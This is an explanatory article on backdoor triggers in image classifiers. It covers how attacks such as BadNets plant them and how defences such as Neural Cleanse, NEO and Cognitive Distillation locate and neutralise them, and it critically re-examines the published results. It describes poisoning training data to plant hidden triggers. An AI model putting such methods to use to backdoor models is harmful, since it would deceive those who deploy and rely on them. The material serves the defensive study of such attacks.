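# Finding backdoor triggers in single images by mask search and minimal-pattern extraction

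## What does it mean to search one image for the pattern that decides its label?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. The models discussed here are image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can plant a backdoor when the model's owner pays someone else to train it, downloads a ready-made model, or trains on pictures from an untrusted source.

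In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) backdoored a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs to its training set, each with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the sign and each relabelled as a speed limit. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmodified pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on unmodified pictures. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

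The small gap in accuracy makes the attack hard to catch, because a buyer would normally test a model on held-out images, none of which contain the trigger. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an image altered just enough to fool a model with no backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial change works on one image and fails on others, while a single backdoor trigger works on almost any image the attacker adds it to.

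The yellow square is a patch trigger, which replaces only the pixels in one small region. A full-image trigger changes pixels everywhere. The simplest way to make one is blending. If $v$ is a pattern as large as the picture $x$, the attacker replaces every pixel by $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)x$, so that at $\lambda = 0.2$ the pattern contributes a fifth of each pixel's value and shows up as a faint overlay. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), also lists simulated reflections and style transfer. *WaNet* (2021), by Nguyen and Tran, bends the picture slightly with a smooth warping field instead of adding a pattern, and people are bad at noticing the result.

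This matters when searching an image for a trigger, because covering the Post-it note disables it, but a warp has no obvious place to cover. It isn't even clear at first what "the region that carries the trigger" would mean for a warp.

### What a defender can ask of one image

Whether an image carries a trigger, where the trigger is, and what label the image would have had without it are separate questions, and a method can answer one without the others. A detector that only flags an image as suspicious lets the defender reject it, but a self-driving car that rejects an image of a road sign still doesn't know what the sign says. Locating the trigger lets an investigator examine it. Repairing the prediction requires still more, because the defender has to neutralise the trigger while leaving enough of the image for the model to classify.

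*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls all of these data-level defences. Model-level defences, by contrast, examine or patch the network itself. A data-level defence sits in front of the classifier and handles every input, so its speed matters a great deal.

A few measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-bearing inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images from the target class when they compute it, because a speed-limit sign, for example, should be labeled a speed limit even without a trigger. For a detector, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned inputs it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it flags. Both rates depend on the defender's alarm threshold. The AUROC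 summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when poisoned images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% catches 90 of them but also flags 495 clean images, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. If half the images were poisoned, about 95% of its alarms would be real. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this difference because it tracks precision, the share of alarms that are real, as the threshold loosens and the detector catches more poisoned images. It falls sharply when false alarms outnumber the rare poisoned images.

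How a defender can search also depends on their access to the model. A white-box defender can read the network's weights and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel or internal value changed slightly. A black-box defender can only submit images and read the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides black-box attackers into those who see the model's confidence scores and those who see only the final label, and the same division is useful for defenders. Several older papers use "black box" for any model whose inner workings they do not interpret, even though their methods need its gradients. Below, black-box access means query access only.

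### Why search, when a heatmap is cheaper

The quick way to ask which part of a picture matters is a gradient heatmap. The best-known recipe comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. A convolutional network turns the picture into a stack of small feature maps $A^k$, each recording where some visual feature occurs. Grad-CAM takes the score $y^c$ for class $c$, computes its gradient with respect to every position of every map in the last convolutional layer, and averages those gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

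$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a map. The heatmap $L^c$ is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero (the ReLU). Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses interpretability tools of this general kind to detect localized attacks.

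The heatmap is coarse. For VGG, a common network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide. A more serious problem is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the picture, while the defender wants to know what would happen if a whole region were gone. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Its gradient is $w$ for every picture, so a plain gradient map can't be used to tell which parts of a particular picture mattered. They also tested a real network on a picture of a truck, where a heatmap method other than Grad-CAM had highlighted the back bumper. When they blurred the area around the bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

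A search avoids this by changing the picture and running the model on the result. If covering a region changes the label, then the label depended on that region, at least for that way of covering it. Some searches need no gradients. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, find decisive sets of pixels using only queries to the model, which takes about six seconds per image on a standard network. That is slow for a detector that has to check every frame from a car's camera.

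### Deletion and preservation

A mask $m$ assigns each pixel a value from 0 (replaced by some filler) to 1 (kept). A deletion search looks for the smallest region whose removal changes the prediction. A preservation search looks for the smallest region that keeps the prediction the same when everything else is removed. The two searches can find different regions, although they find the same one when the trigger is a single yellow square.

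Suppose the attacker trains the model so that either of two yellow spots forces the label "speed limit", and submits a stop sign carrying both, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. Each spot covers nine pixels, and for simplicity the search must keep or cover each spot whole. The preservation search returns either spot, chosen arbitrarily, because nine pixels are enough to force the label. The deletion search has to return both spots, eighteen pixels, because if only one is covered, the other still forces the label. If the backdoor instead fires only when both spots are present, the preservation search returns eighteen pixels and the deletion search returns nine.

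If an image has two redundant spots, the label won't change when a deletion search covers one small square at a time, so the search will classify the image as clean. A preservation search will find a suspiciously small pattern and can flag the image, but covering only the spot it found won't fix the label, because the other spot still determines it.

Ordinary pictures show the same split. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) ran both searches on a photograph of seals. They call the two targets the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. The sufficient region was a small piece showing parts of one seal's face and its whiskers, on which the classifier was still over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to take out all the evidence for seals. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations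 for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite as the general pattern, with deleting the evidence for a class usually taking fewer pixels than preserving it. The two-spot case suggests why both can be true. Deletion has to remove every redundant piece of evidence, but when the classifier needs several pieces together, removing one is enough, while preservation has to keep them all.

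Kelly and Chockler formally define the two notions as sufficient and necessary sets of pixels, each minimal in that no smaller part of the set would do. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls the sufficient kind a minimal sufficient pixel set. Kelly and Chockler observe that if the model already gives the label to a completely masked picture, the smallest sufficient set is empty, so a preservation search can return nothing for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. They also observe that image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that showing the model more of the original picture can change its answer. In one of their examples, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt, and the whole photograph was again labelled a ladybug. A search that trims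 the full picture until the label changes may therefore not have found the smallest region. Trying every mask is infeasible, since even a 32-by-32 picture has $2^{1024}$ of them, so every practical method takes a shortcut, such as trying only one shape or letting mask values vary continuously so that gradient descent can adjust them.

### How the search became an optimisation problem

Fong and Vedaldi took the second shortcut. Their aim was to explain predictions, and backdoors did not come into it. Write $\Phi(x_0; m)$ for the picture $x_0$ after the mask has been applied, and $f_c$ for the model's score for class $c$. Their deletion search solves

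$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\ \lambda \|\mathbf{1} - m\|_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big)$$

The first term measures how much of the picture the mask removes, and the second is the score after masking. Minimising their sum gives a mask that removes little but lowers the score a lot, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off between the two. The preservation version instead minimises $\lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$, which gives a mask that keeps little of the picture but still keeps the score high.

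Removing a region always means putting something else there. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and heavy blur. None of these is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green filler may resemble grass and so raise the classifier's score for animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Worse, an unconstrained optimiser tends to find masks that act as adversarial examples. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's images, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead drew sharp artefacts in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. Such a mask would mislead a defender, because it would be small and flip the label without marking a trigger.

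Their remedy was to make such masks hard to express. They optimised a coarse mask (28 by 28 for the network they used) and enlarged it smoothly, shifted it at random by a few pixels at each step, and added a total-variation penalty, which charges for abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$\min_{m}\ \lambda_1\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau); m))\big]$$

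The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ averages over the random shifts $\tau$. This works, but Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method did poorly on very small objects, which they attributed to the size and smoothness penalties. This weakness matters for backdoors because triggers are often very small.

The same paper contains an early hint that masks could be used as a detector. Fong and Vedaldi computed masks for clean and adversarial pictures and trained a second classifier that told them apart with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the mask to an adversarial picture restored the original label about 41% of the time. The adversarial pictures were tested on a model with no backdoor, so neither figure carries over to backdoors, but the gap between them fits the earlier point that detection is easier than repair.

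Two follow-ups addressed weaknesses in this scheme. In one, Dabkowski and Gal combined the two searches, looking for a single region that is enough on its own to produce the prediction and whose removal destroys it. They then trained a separate network to output such masks in a single pass, at more than a hundred images per second. This is much faster than optimising a new mask for each image, but the network is trained on ordinary images, so one would have to check that it still marks the right region when an image contains a trigger that was not in its training data.

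Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected to the exchange rate $\lambda$. Score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so a different $\lambda$ gives a different mask and there is no clear way to compare the two. They fixed the area instead. For each fraction $a$ of the picture they found the smooth mask $m_a$ of exactly that area with the highest score, and then took the smallest area that reaches a set score $\Phi_0$:

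$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x_0; m_a)) \ge \Phi_0\}$$

This method measures the size of the decisive region as a number that can be compared across images, which is what a size-based detector needs. It takes a lot of computation, with 1,600 optimisation steps for each area tried. The smallest area tried was 5% of the image, several times the size of a typical patch trigger.

### One image, or one trigger per class

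The searches so far start from a single picture. The best-known use of a mask search against backdoors, Neural Cleanse, starts from the model. Wang and colleagues take a set $X$ of clean pictures and, for each label $y_t$ in turn, look for one small pattern that would push all of them into that label:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

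Here $\Delta$ holds the colours of the candidate trigger, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\ell$ is the classification error. Unlike the masks above, this one replaces the picture with the candidate trigger where it is 1. A label with a backdoor should need a much smaller pattern than the others, since the attacker has already built a shortcut to it. Wang and colleagues compare the mask sizes across labels, measure how far each lies from the median in units of the typical deviation, and flag any label more than 2 units below the median. All six of their backdoored models had a label more than 3 units out, and no clean model had one more than 2 units out.

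Neural Cleanse can therefore identify a backdoored model before anyone has used the trigger, which no search of a single picture can do. However, it needs gradients, a set of clean pictures and a separate run for every label. The runs took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. It also assumes that one fixed pattern works on every picture, and the pattern it recovers may differ from the attacker's trigger. For one model whose trigger covered 3,481 pixels, the search returned a pattern with a mask size of 311 in a different part of the picture, and this pattern still activated the backdoor.

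Searching one suspicious image cannot show that a model is free of backdoors, but if the image is poisoned, it contains the real trigger, and the search only has to find it. Wang and colleagues considered scanning inputs but set the idea aside, reasoning that a trigger can take any shape and may occupy only a few pixels in a corner. Two later defences scan inputs anyway. NEO is a deletion search that uses only one shape, a coloured square that it slides over the image. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents Cognitive Distillation, a preservation search that optimises a mask for each image and treats an unusually small mask as the sign of a backdoor.

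## How does NEO find a trigger by covering parts of the image?

NEO is a filter that runs alongside an image classifier and checks each incoming picture for a small patch trigger. When it finds one, it covers the trigger and returns the classifier's label for the covered picture. Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, and a journal version with more experiments followed in 2022. NEO uses only the classifier's final labels, so a defender can use it without seeing confidence scores.

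This kind of deletion search is difficult mainly because covering part of a clean picture can also change its label, for example if the square hides the digits on a speed-limit sign. Much of NEO's design serves to distinguish these accidental changes from those caused by covering a trigger.

### Covering the picture

NEO first chooses a colour for its square, which Udeshi and colleagues call the trigger blocker. The colour should differ from the trigger's, because a yellow blocker on a yellow trigger would change nothing. NEO therefore uses the image's dominant colour, which is unlikely to be the trigger's because a small trigger contributes few pixels. To find this colour, NEO sorts the pixels into $k=3$ groups of similar colour by k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each pixel to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average colour of its pixels. NEO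 then takes the centre of the largest group.

Udeshi and colleagues also expected the dominant colour to make the covered picture resemble the clean original. They compared colour histograms for a set of face pictures, and for 97.67% of the faces the covered picture was closer to the clean one than the poisoned one was. But a histogram doesn't record where each colour appears, so this test can't show that the classifier will recognise the same face.

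Next, NEO places the blocker at a random position $p$ on the picture $x$ and runs the classifier $f$ on the resulting picture $x_p$ to get a label. It repeats this 400 times on the same picture and lists every position where $f(x_p) \neq f(x)$ as a candidate. If no position changes the label, NEO treats the picture as clean.

### Telling a trigger from an ordinary patch

NEO checks a candidate by pasting it onto other pictures. Suppose the classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 7, but as a 2 with the blocker in place. NEO cuts out the pixels the blocker covered and pastes them, at the same position, onto clean training pictures of 2s. The classifier should label most of these pictures as 7s if the pixels contain a trigger for that label, and still as 2s if they contain only a stroke of the original digit.

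More formally, let $B = f(x_p)$ be the label after covering, and let $C_B$ be a random set of clean training pictures of class $B$, called the check set. Write $z \leftarrow x[p]$ for the picture $z$ with the pixels at position $p$ copied from $x$. NEO computes the share of check pictures whose label changes,

$$s(p) = \frac{1}{|C_B|}\sum_{z \in C_B} \mathbf{1}\big[f(z \leftarrow x[p]) \neq f(z)\big],$$

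and confirms the trigger if $s(p)$ exceeds a threshold $\Lambda_T$. This adds something like a preservation test to the deletion search, because it keeps the suspicious patch and replaces everything around it. It also relies on the property that separates a backdoor trigger from most other influential patches, which is that the trigger works on almost any picture.

The published descriptions of NEO are inconsistent on a few details that anyone reimplementing it has to settle. In the text of the 2022 version, NEO counts only check pictures that switch to the suspicious label (7 in the example), but in the pseudocode, as in the formula above, it counts any change of label. The pseudocode is more lenient because it also counts label changes that occur merely because the pasted patch hides part of a digit. Udeshi and colleagues compared the labels of the wrong pair of pictures in the 2019 pseudocode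 and corrected this in the later version. In the 2022 algorithm, the check set comes from class $B$, but the same paper's discussion of attackers who adapt to NEO says that the current version draws it from all classes and presents using class $B$ as a modification. It is therefore unclear which check set produced the main results.

The threshold comes from a separate experiment on clean pictures. NEO cuts a random patch of the blocker's size from a random clean picture, pastes it onto 1,000 other clean pictures, and records the share $r$ whose labels change. It does this ten times and averages the results to get $R_{av}$, an estimate of how often a harmless patch changes a label. The defender then picks a threshold with

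$$R_{av} \ll \Lambda_T < 1 - R_{av}.$$

If harmless patches change 5% of labels, for instance, any threshold well above 0.05 and below 0.95 satisfies the rule. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives a range rather than the best value. They used thresholds of 0.9 for handwritten digits, 0.8 for traffic signs and 0.475 for faces.

The calibration probably underestimates the risk of false alarms. It uses random patches, many of which will be empty background, but the patches that reach the confirmation step have already changed a label when covered, so they are more influential than average. For example, pasting one person's eyes at the same position onto other faces may well change more labels than pasting a random patch. Averaging over ten patches also hides how much they differ, and one unusually influential patch is enough to cause a false alarm.

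### What happens after the first find

Once NEO confirms a trigger, it stops searching. It saves the position and places the blocker there on every later picture, using that picture's own dominant colour. If the label changes, NEO runs the confirmation step again and assigns the new label only if the trigger is confirmed. Otherwise, the picture keeps its original label.

This makes NEO much faster after the first poisoned picture, since the initial search accounts for most of its running time and most later pictures need one extra query instead of 400. But if NEO wrongly confirms a patch in a clean picture, the published algorithm stores that position and never searches again, so it would miss a real trigger elsewhere in all later pictures. A defender could reduce this risk by repeating the full search from time to time or by requiring the same position to be found in two pictures.

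The patch that NEO cuts out also gives the defender a copy of the trigger. Udeshi and colleagues recovered all six triggers they tried on the digit and traffic-sign models, including an L-shaped mark, a flower and a bomb. The copy includes any background under the blocker, but the trigger pixels are the attacker's own, which Neural Cleanse can't guarantee.

### What NEO assumes

NEO requires the trigger to be small and compact. Udeshi and colleagues call a trigger localised if the square enclosing it covers less than a set percentage of the image, and they assume at most 10% when estimating the search effort. They exclude triggers spread across the image, such as a blended pattern or a warp.

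The defender also has to choose the size of the blocker, because the algorithm has no step for finding it. Udeshi and colleagues don't report the sizes they used. According to the *input_filtering* page of TrojanZoo, a software library of backdoor attacks and defences, NEO assumes the defender knows the trigger's size. In practice a rough upper limit may be enough, because a blocker that is too large still covers the trigger. But a larger blocker also hides more of the picture, which causes more accidental label changes and makes the repaired label less reliable.

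NEO can reuse a position only if the trigger appears in the same place every time. Udeshi and colleagues call this a fixed but unknown "relative position". Gu and colleagues, who made the traffic-sign models, placed each trigger at the bottom of the sign and scaled it to the sign's size. Signs appear at different places and distances, so no single pixel position would cover all the triggers. NEO would have to measure the position relative to the sign, which requires knowing where the sign is.

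Finally, NEO needs clean pictures for both the check set and the calibration. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but someone with only a query interface and a stream of possibly poisoned pictures can't run the confirmation step as published. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method called TRIM that drops several of these assumptions. TRIM divides the picture into regions with a segmentation model, fills in candidate regions one at a time and checks whether the label changes. It needs no clean pictures and doesn't assume the trigger's size or position.

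### How likely is a random square to cover the trigger?

Consider a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a blocker of 6 by 6 and a trigger of 3 by 3. If the blocker has to lie entirely inside the picture, its top-left corner can take 27 positions along each side, which makes $27^2 = 729$ placements. For a trigger well inside the picture, the blocker can shift by up to three pixels in each direction and still cover all of it. That leaves 4 positions along each side, or 16 placements. A trigger in the extreme corner allows only one. If $c$ of the 729 placements cover the trigger, the chance that at least one of $N$ random tries does so is

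$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{c}{729}\right)^N.$$

| Position of the 3×3 trigger | Placements that cover it | Chance in 400 tries | Chance in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside the picture | 16 | 99.99% | 89% |
| Touching one edge, away from the corners | 4 | 89% | 42% |
| In the extreme corner | 1 | 42% | 13% |

The last column matters because TrojanZoo's version of NEO makes 100 tries by default, not 400.

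Random placement does worst in the corners, where triggers are common because a mark there doesn't hide the object. The problem is worse in larger pictures. If the picture is 224 by 224 and the blocker and trigger grow in proportion, to 42 by 42 and 21 by 21, the chance of completely covering a trigger is still 99.7% in the interior but falls to 1.2% in the extreme corner.

Udeshi and colleagues state, without a derivation, that a random blocker needs 100 tries on average to "almost fully cover" a localised trigger. They treat this as an upper bound on the number of tries, but a search can take longer than average. If each try has a 1% chance of covering the trigger, 100 tries succeed only 63% of the time, while the 400 they used succeed 98% of the time. In the small example, the average is about 46 tries for an interior trigger and 729 for one in the corner.

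Placing the blocker on a regular grid would avoid the problem. In the 32-by-32 picture, starting it at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 26 along each side gives 64 placements. As long as the trigger is no larger than the defender assumed, at least one placement covers it completely. This takes less than a sixth of the queries NEO makes.

In practice, covering only part of the trigger may be enough to disable it, which would make the random search better than these figures suggest. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) provides some support for this, reporting that an attack's success is sensitive to differences between the trigger on a test picture and the one used in training, including in shape and pixel values. Hiding a few of the trigger's pixels could therefore be enough.

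But the same sensitivity can make the confirmation step fail. If the blocker hides half of the trigger, NEO pastes only that half onto the check pictures, which may not be enough to change their labels. For a partial cover to pass both steps, the hidden part must be enough to activate the backdoor and the visible part must not be, which usually means hiding most of the trigger. Suppose that in the corner example any six of the nine pixels activate the backdoor but three do not. Two more placements then work, each one pixel away from the corner along one side, and the chance of success in 400 tries rises from 42% to 81%.

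### How many poisoned pictures NEO found

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on three backdoored models. The traffic-sign model came from Gu and colleagues. The second was VGG Face, a face-recognition network that another group had backdoored with TrojanNN, an attack that retrains an existing model without needing its original training data. Udeshi and colleagues trained the third themselves, following the *BadNets* recipe, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For each model they made a stream of 500 pictures and put triggers on 50 of them, scattered at random. The table gives the results before and after the confirmation step.

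| Model | Threshold $\Lambda_T$ | TPR before | TPR after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.8 | 80% | 76% | 3.33% | 1.77% |
| VGG Face | 0.475 | 86% | 86% | 8.67% | 0% |
| MNIST digits | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The confirmation step helped most on faces. Before it, NEO had flagged 82 pictures, 39 of them clean. Confirmation cleared all 39 without losing any of the 43 poisoned ones. On traffic signs, it cleared only 7 of 15 false alarms and lost 2 real detections. This may be because the sign model has only three classes, so a patch with ordinary features of one class is more likely to change another sign's label.

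The perfect score on digits is due in large part to the data. Udeshi and colleagues point out that the digits are simple black-and-white pictures with the information in the centre and the trigger usually near the edge. Gu and colleagues also checked that the bottom right corner, where they put their triggers, is always dark in the clean pictures. The dominant colour of these pictures is close to black, so covering the corner with that colour almost exactly restores the original.

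Some of the misses on faces were harmless. Udeshi and colleagues compared the labels in the repaired stream with those for clean versions of the same 500 pictures. They used the Jaccard index, which here is the number of picture-label pairs that the two sets share, divided by the number of different pairs in total. It rose from 0.8349 before NEO to 0.9841 after, which means that the number of pictures with matching labels rose from 455 to 496. The triggers had therefore changed 45 labels, and only 4 were still wrong after the repair. Since NEO missed 7 poisoned pictures, at least 3 of them must already have had the same label as their clean versions. A deletion search can't detect a trigger that has no effect, because covering it doesn't change the label.

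The samples are small. NEO detected 38 of 50 poisoned traffic signs, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%, even if the images are treated as independent tests. They aren't quite independent, because every detection after the first relies on the position NEO found earlier.

A weakness of the reported false positive rates is that they mostly measure how often covering one known position causes a false alarm. With 50 poisoned pictures scattered among 500, only about nine clean pictures come before the first poisoned one on average. If NEO finds the trigger in that picture, it checks the remaining 440 or so clean pictures with a single placement each. In ordinary use, a classifier might process thousands of clean pictures before an attack, or might have no backdoor at all. NEO would then try 400 placements on each picture, giving many more chances for an accidental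 label change. Udeshi and colleagues did run streams in which the first poisoned picture came later, but they used them to measure running time.

On traffic signs, 38 of the 46 images flagged after confirmation (83%) were poisoned. With the same true and false positive rates, that share would fall to about 30% if only 1% of the images carried a trigger.

### How well the repaired labels hold up

In a separate experiment, Udeshi and colleagues put a trigger on each of 547 pictures of stop signs and ran NEO on all of them. They did this for three models, each with its own trigger. The table counts the labels the models gave, with counts for the poisoned pictures to the left of each arrow and counts for the repaired pictures to the right.

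| Label | Clean pictures | Yellow square | Flower | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (correct) | 504 | 30 → 406 | 10 → 443 | 16 → 416 |
| Speed limit (attacker's target) | 28 | 458 → 79 | 478 → 39 | 473 → 70 |
| Warning sign | 9 | 7 → 10 | 6 → 12 | 6 → 9 |
| No sign found | 6 | 52 → 52 | 53 → 53 | 52 → 52 |

Accuracy on the clean pictures was 92.14%. The triggers pushed accuracy below 6%, and the repair raised it to 74.22% for the yellow square, 80.99% for the flower and 76.05% for the bomb. These results are still 17.9, 11.2 and 16.1 percentage points below the original accuracy. Udeshi and colleagues summarise the loss on traffic signs as about 11% "for various patterns", which matches only the flower, the best of the three.

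Much of the remaining damage comes from signs that the models don't detect, as the last row shows. These models are object detectors, which first have to find a sign in the picture and then classify it. The triggers raised the number of pictures with no detected sign from 6 to 52 or 53, and NEO didn't reduce that number. With the flower, this increase accounts for 47 of the 61 correct labels still missing after the repair. A count of wrong labels alone would not include these missed detections.

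The repair worked better on the other two models. On 500 digits, NEO restored every label for each of three trigger shapes. On 2,622 face pictures, accuracy was 74.87% without triggers, 6.37% with them and 73.61% after NEO. The small drop from the trigger-free accuracy suggests that the blocker rarely hid anything the network needed, at least for this one trigger. Udeshi and colleagues couldn't test other triggers on the face network because only one model with a localised trigger was publicly available.

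They also compared the attack success rate that remains after NEO with figures for two defences that alter the model. Neural Cleanse retrains the model to ignore the trigger it has recovered. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the network.

| Model | NEO | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
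| VGG Face | 1.91% | 3.7% | not given |
| MNIST digits | 0.0% | 0.53% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 7.1% | not given | 28.8% |

Udeshi and colleagues conclude that NEO outperforms both, but the traffic-sign row does not compare like with like. Their 7.1% equals the share of flower pictures that the model still labelled as speed limits after the repair, 39 of 547. The same calculation gives 14.4% for the yellow square and 12.8% for the bomb. The 28.8% for Fine-Pruning comes from an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label is a success for the attacker, and Liu and colleagues defined the success rate for it as

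$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on poisoned pictures}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}}.$$

For NEO's repaired pictures, this formula gives about 19% for the yellow square, 12% for the flower and 17% for the bomb. NEO still does better, but by a much smaller margin, and the two defences were tested against different attacks. The tie on digits is also hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues tested face, speech and traffic-sign recognition and reported no result for MNIST.

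## How does Cognitive Distillation extract a minimal pattern?

Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of a picture that, on its own, makes the model respond as it did to the whole. Huang and colleagues call this part the cognitive pattern. The method uses gradient descent to adjust all the values of a mask at once, so the pattern can have any shape and lie anywhere. NEO instead covers parts of the picture with a blocker to see whether the label changes. Cognitive Distillation requires white-box access, but the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's size, as they do for NEO's blocker.

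### The objective and its filler

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the picture $x$, and let $m$ be the mask. The search solves

$$\min_m\ \|f(x) - f(x_{cp})\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\,TV(m), \qquad x_{cp} = x \odot m + (1-m)\odot\delta.$$

Here $x_{cp}$ is the masked image, with a filler colour $\delta$ replacing whatever the mask removes. Each pixel has one mask value for all three colour channels, so the search can't keep a pixel's red and drop its green.

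The first term adds up the absolute differences between the model's outputs for the masked picture and the original. A mask that keeps everything would minimize this term on its own. The second term, the mask norm, adds $\alpha$ for each fully kept pixel, which pushes the search to remove pixels that the model's outputs don't depend on. The third is the total-variation penalty that Fong and Vedaldi also used to keep masks smooth.

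Black would be the simplest filler, but when Huang and colleagues tried it on a model with a BadNets backdoor whose trigger was a small black-and-white grid, the mask kept the white cells and dropped the black ones. When a mask value changes, the masked picture changes at the rate $x - \delta$, which is zero if the pixel and the filler are both black. Dropping a black pixel therefore lowers the mask-size penalty by $\alpha$ without changing the masked picture or the model's output. In clean pictures of a horse and a peacock, the same effect removed dark parts of the animals. Any other fixed colour would cause this problem for pixels of that colour.

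Cognitive Distillation solves this by drawing a new random filler colour at every step of the search. The same colour is used for the whole picture, and each of its channels is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A black pixel then almost always differs from the filler, and with this change the mask also recovered the trigger's black cells.

Random filler still doesn't treat all colours equally. For a channel with value $x$, the average distance from the filler is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(x^2 + (1-x)^2\big)$. This is 0.5 for black or white but only 0.25 for mid-grey, so removing a mid-grey pixel changes the picture half as much on average. A grey trigger may therefore be a little easier to drop than a black-and-white one.

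Changing the colour also helps against masks that act as adversarial examples. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colours and noise produce such masks more easily than blur does, because they create sharp contrasts. Cognitive Distillation still creates sharp contrasts, but a mask that depends on a particular contrast will fail when the filler changes colour at the next step.

Total variation also helps prevent odd masks by making them outline the main object instead of scattering isolated pixels over the picture. Unlike the coarse masks of Fong and Vedaldi, these have a separate value for every pixel, so they can mark a trigger only a few pixels wide. Huang and colleagues support the random filler and total variation with example masks rather than detection scores. The examples show that the masks look better, but not how much the detector gains.

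### Matching the model's own output

The first term compares two outputs of the same model, so the formula needs no label. This helps because labels in a poisoned training set are unreliable and a new image has none. The computation needed for the search also doesn't grow with the number of classes, whereas Neural Cleanse needs a separate run for each class.

A defender without a label could use the class the model predicts, so not needing a label is a smaller advantage than it first appears. A bigger difference is how much of the output the mask has to reproduce. The preservation search of Fong and Vedaldi rewards a high score for one class and does not penalise a score above the original. In a photograph of a porcupine, for example, Fong and colleagues found that a region covering about 15% of the picture scored higher for "porcupine" than the whole picture did. Cognitive Distillation penalises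 a score that is too high as much as one that is too low.

The pattern also has to match the scores of the classes the model didn't predict. If a model gives a picture of a cat its second-highest score for "dog", the pattern has to preserve the dog score too. A clean picture may therefore need more pixels than preserving its label alone would require. Matching every score also makes an empty mask unlikely. Empty masks were a problem for searches that preserve only the label, because a model might classify every blank picture as a cat. But it would rarely give blank pictures of every colour the same ten scores as a particular photograph.

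Huang and colleagues test two versions of the method. CD-L matches the logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. CD-F matches the deep features, the values from the last convolutional layer. CD-F's target is stricter because most image classifiers compute their logits from these features, so two images with identical features also have identical logits, but the reverse isn't true. CD-F could also work on a network that produces features but no class scores.

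The search could also match probabilities, but they hardly change when a model is confident. With two classes, if the gap between the logits shrinks from 10 to 7, the winning class's probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.91%. A search that matched probabilities could therefore remove a lot of evidence before the first term increased noticeably.

### Settings, and a check against the code

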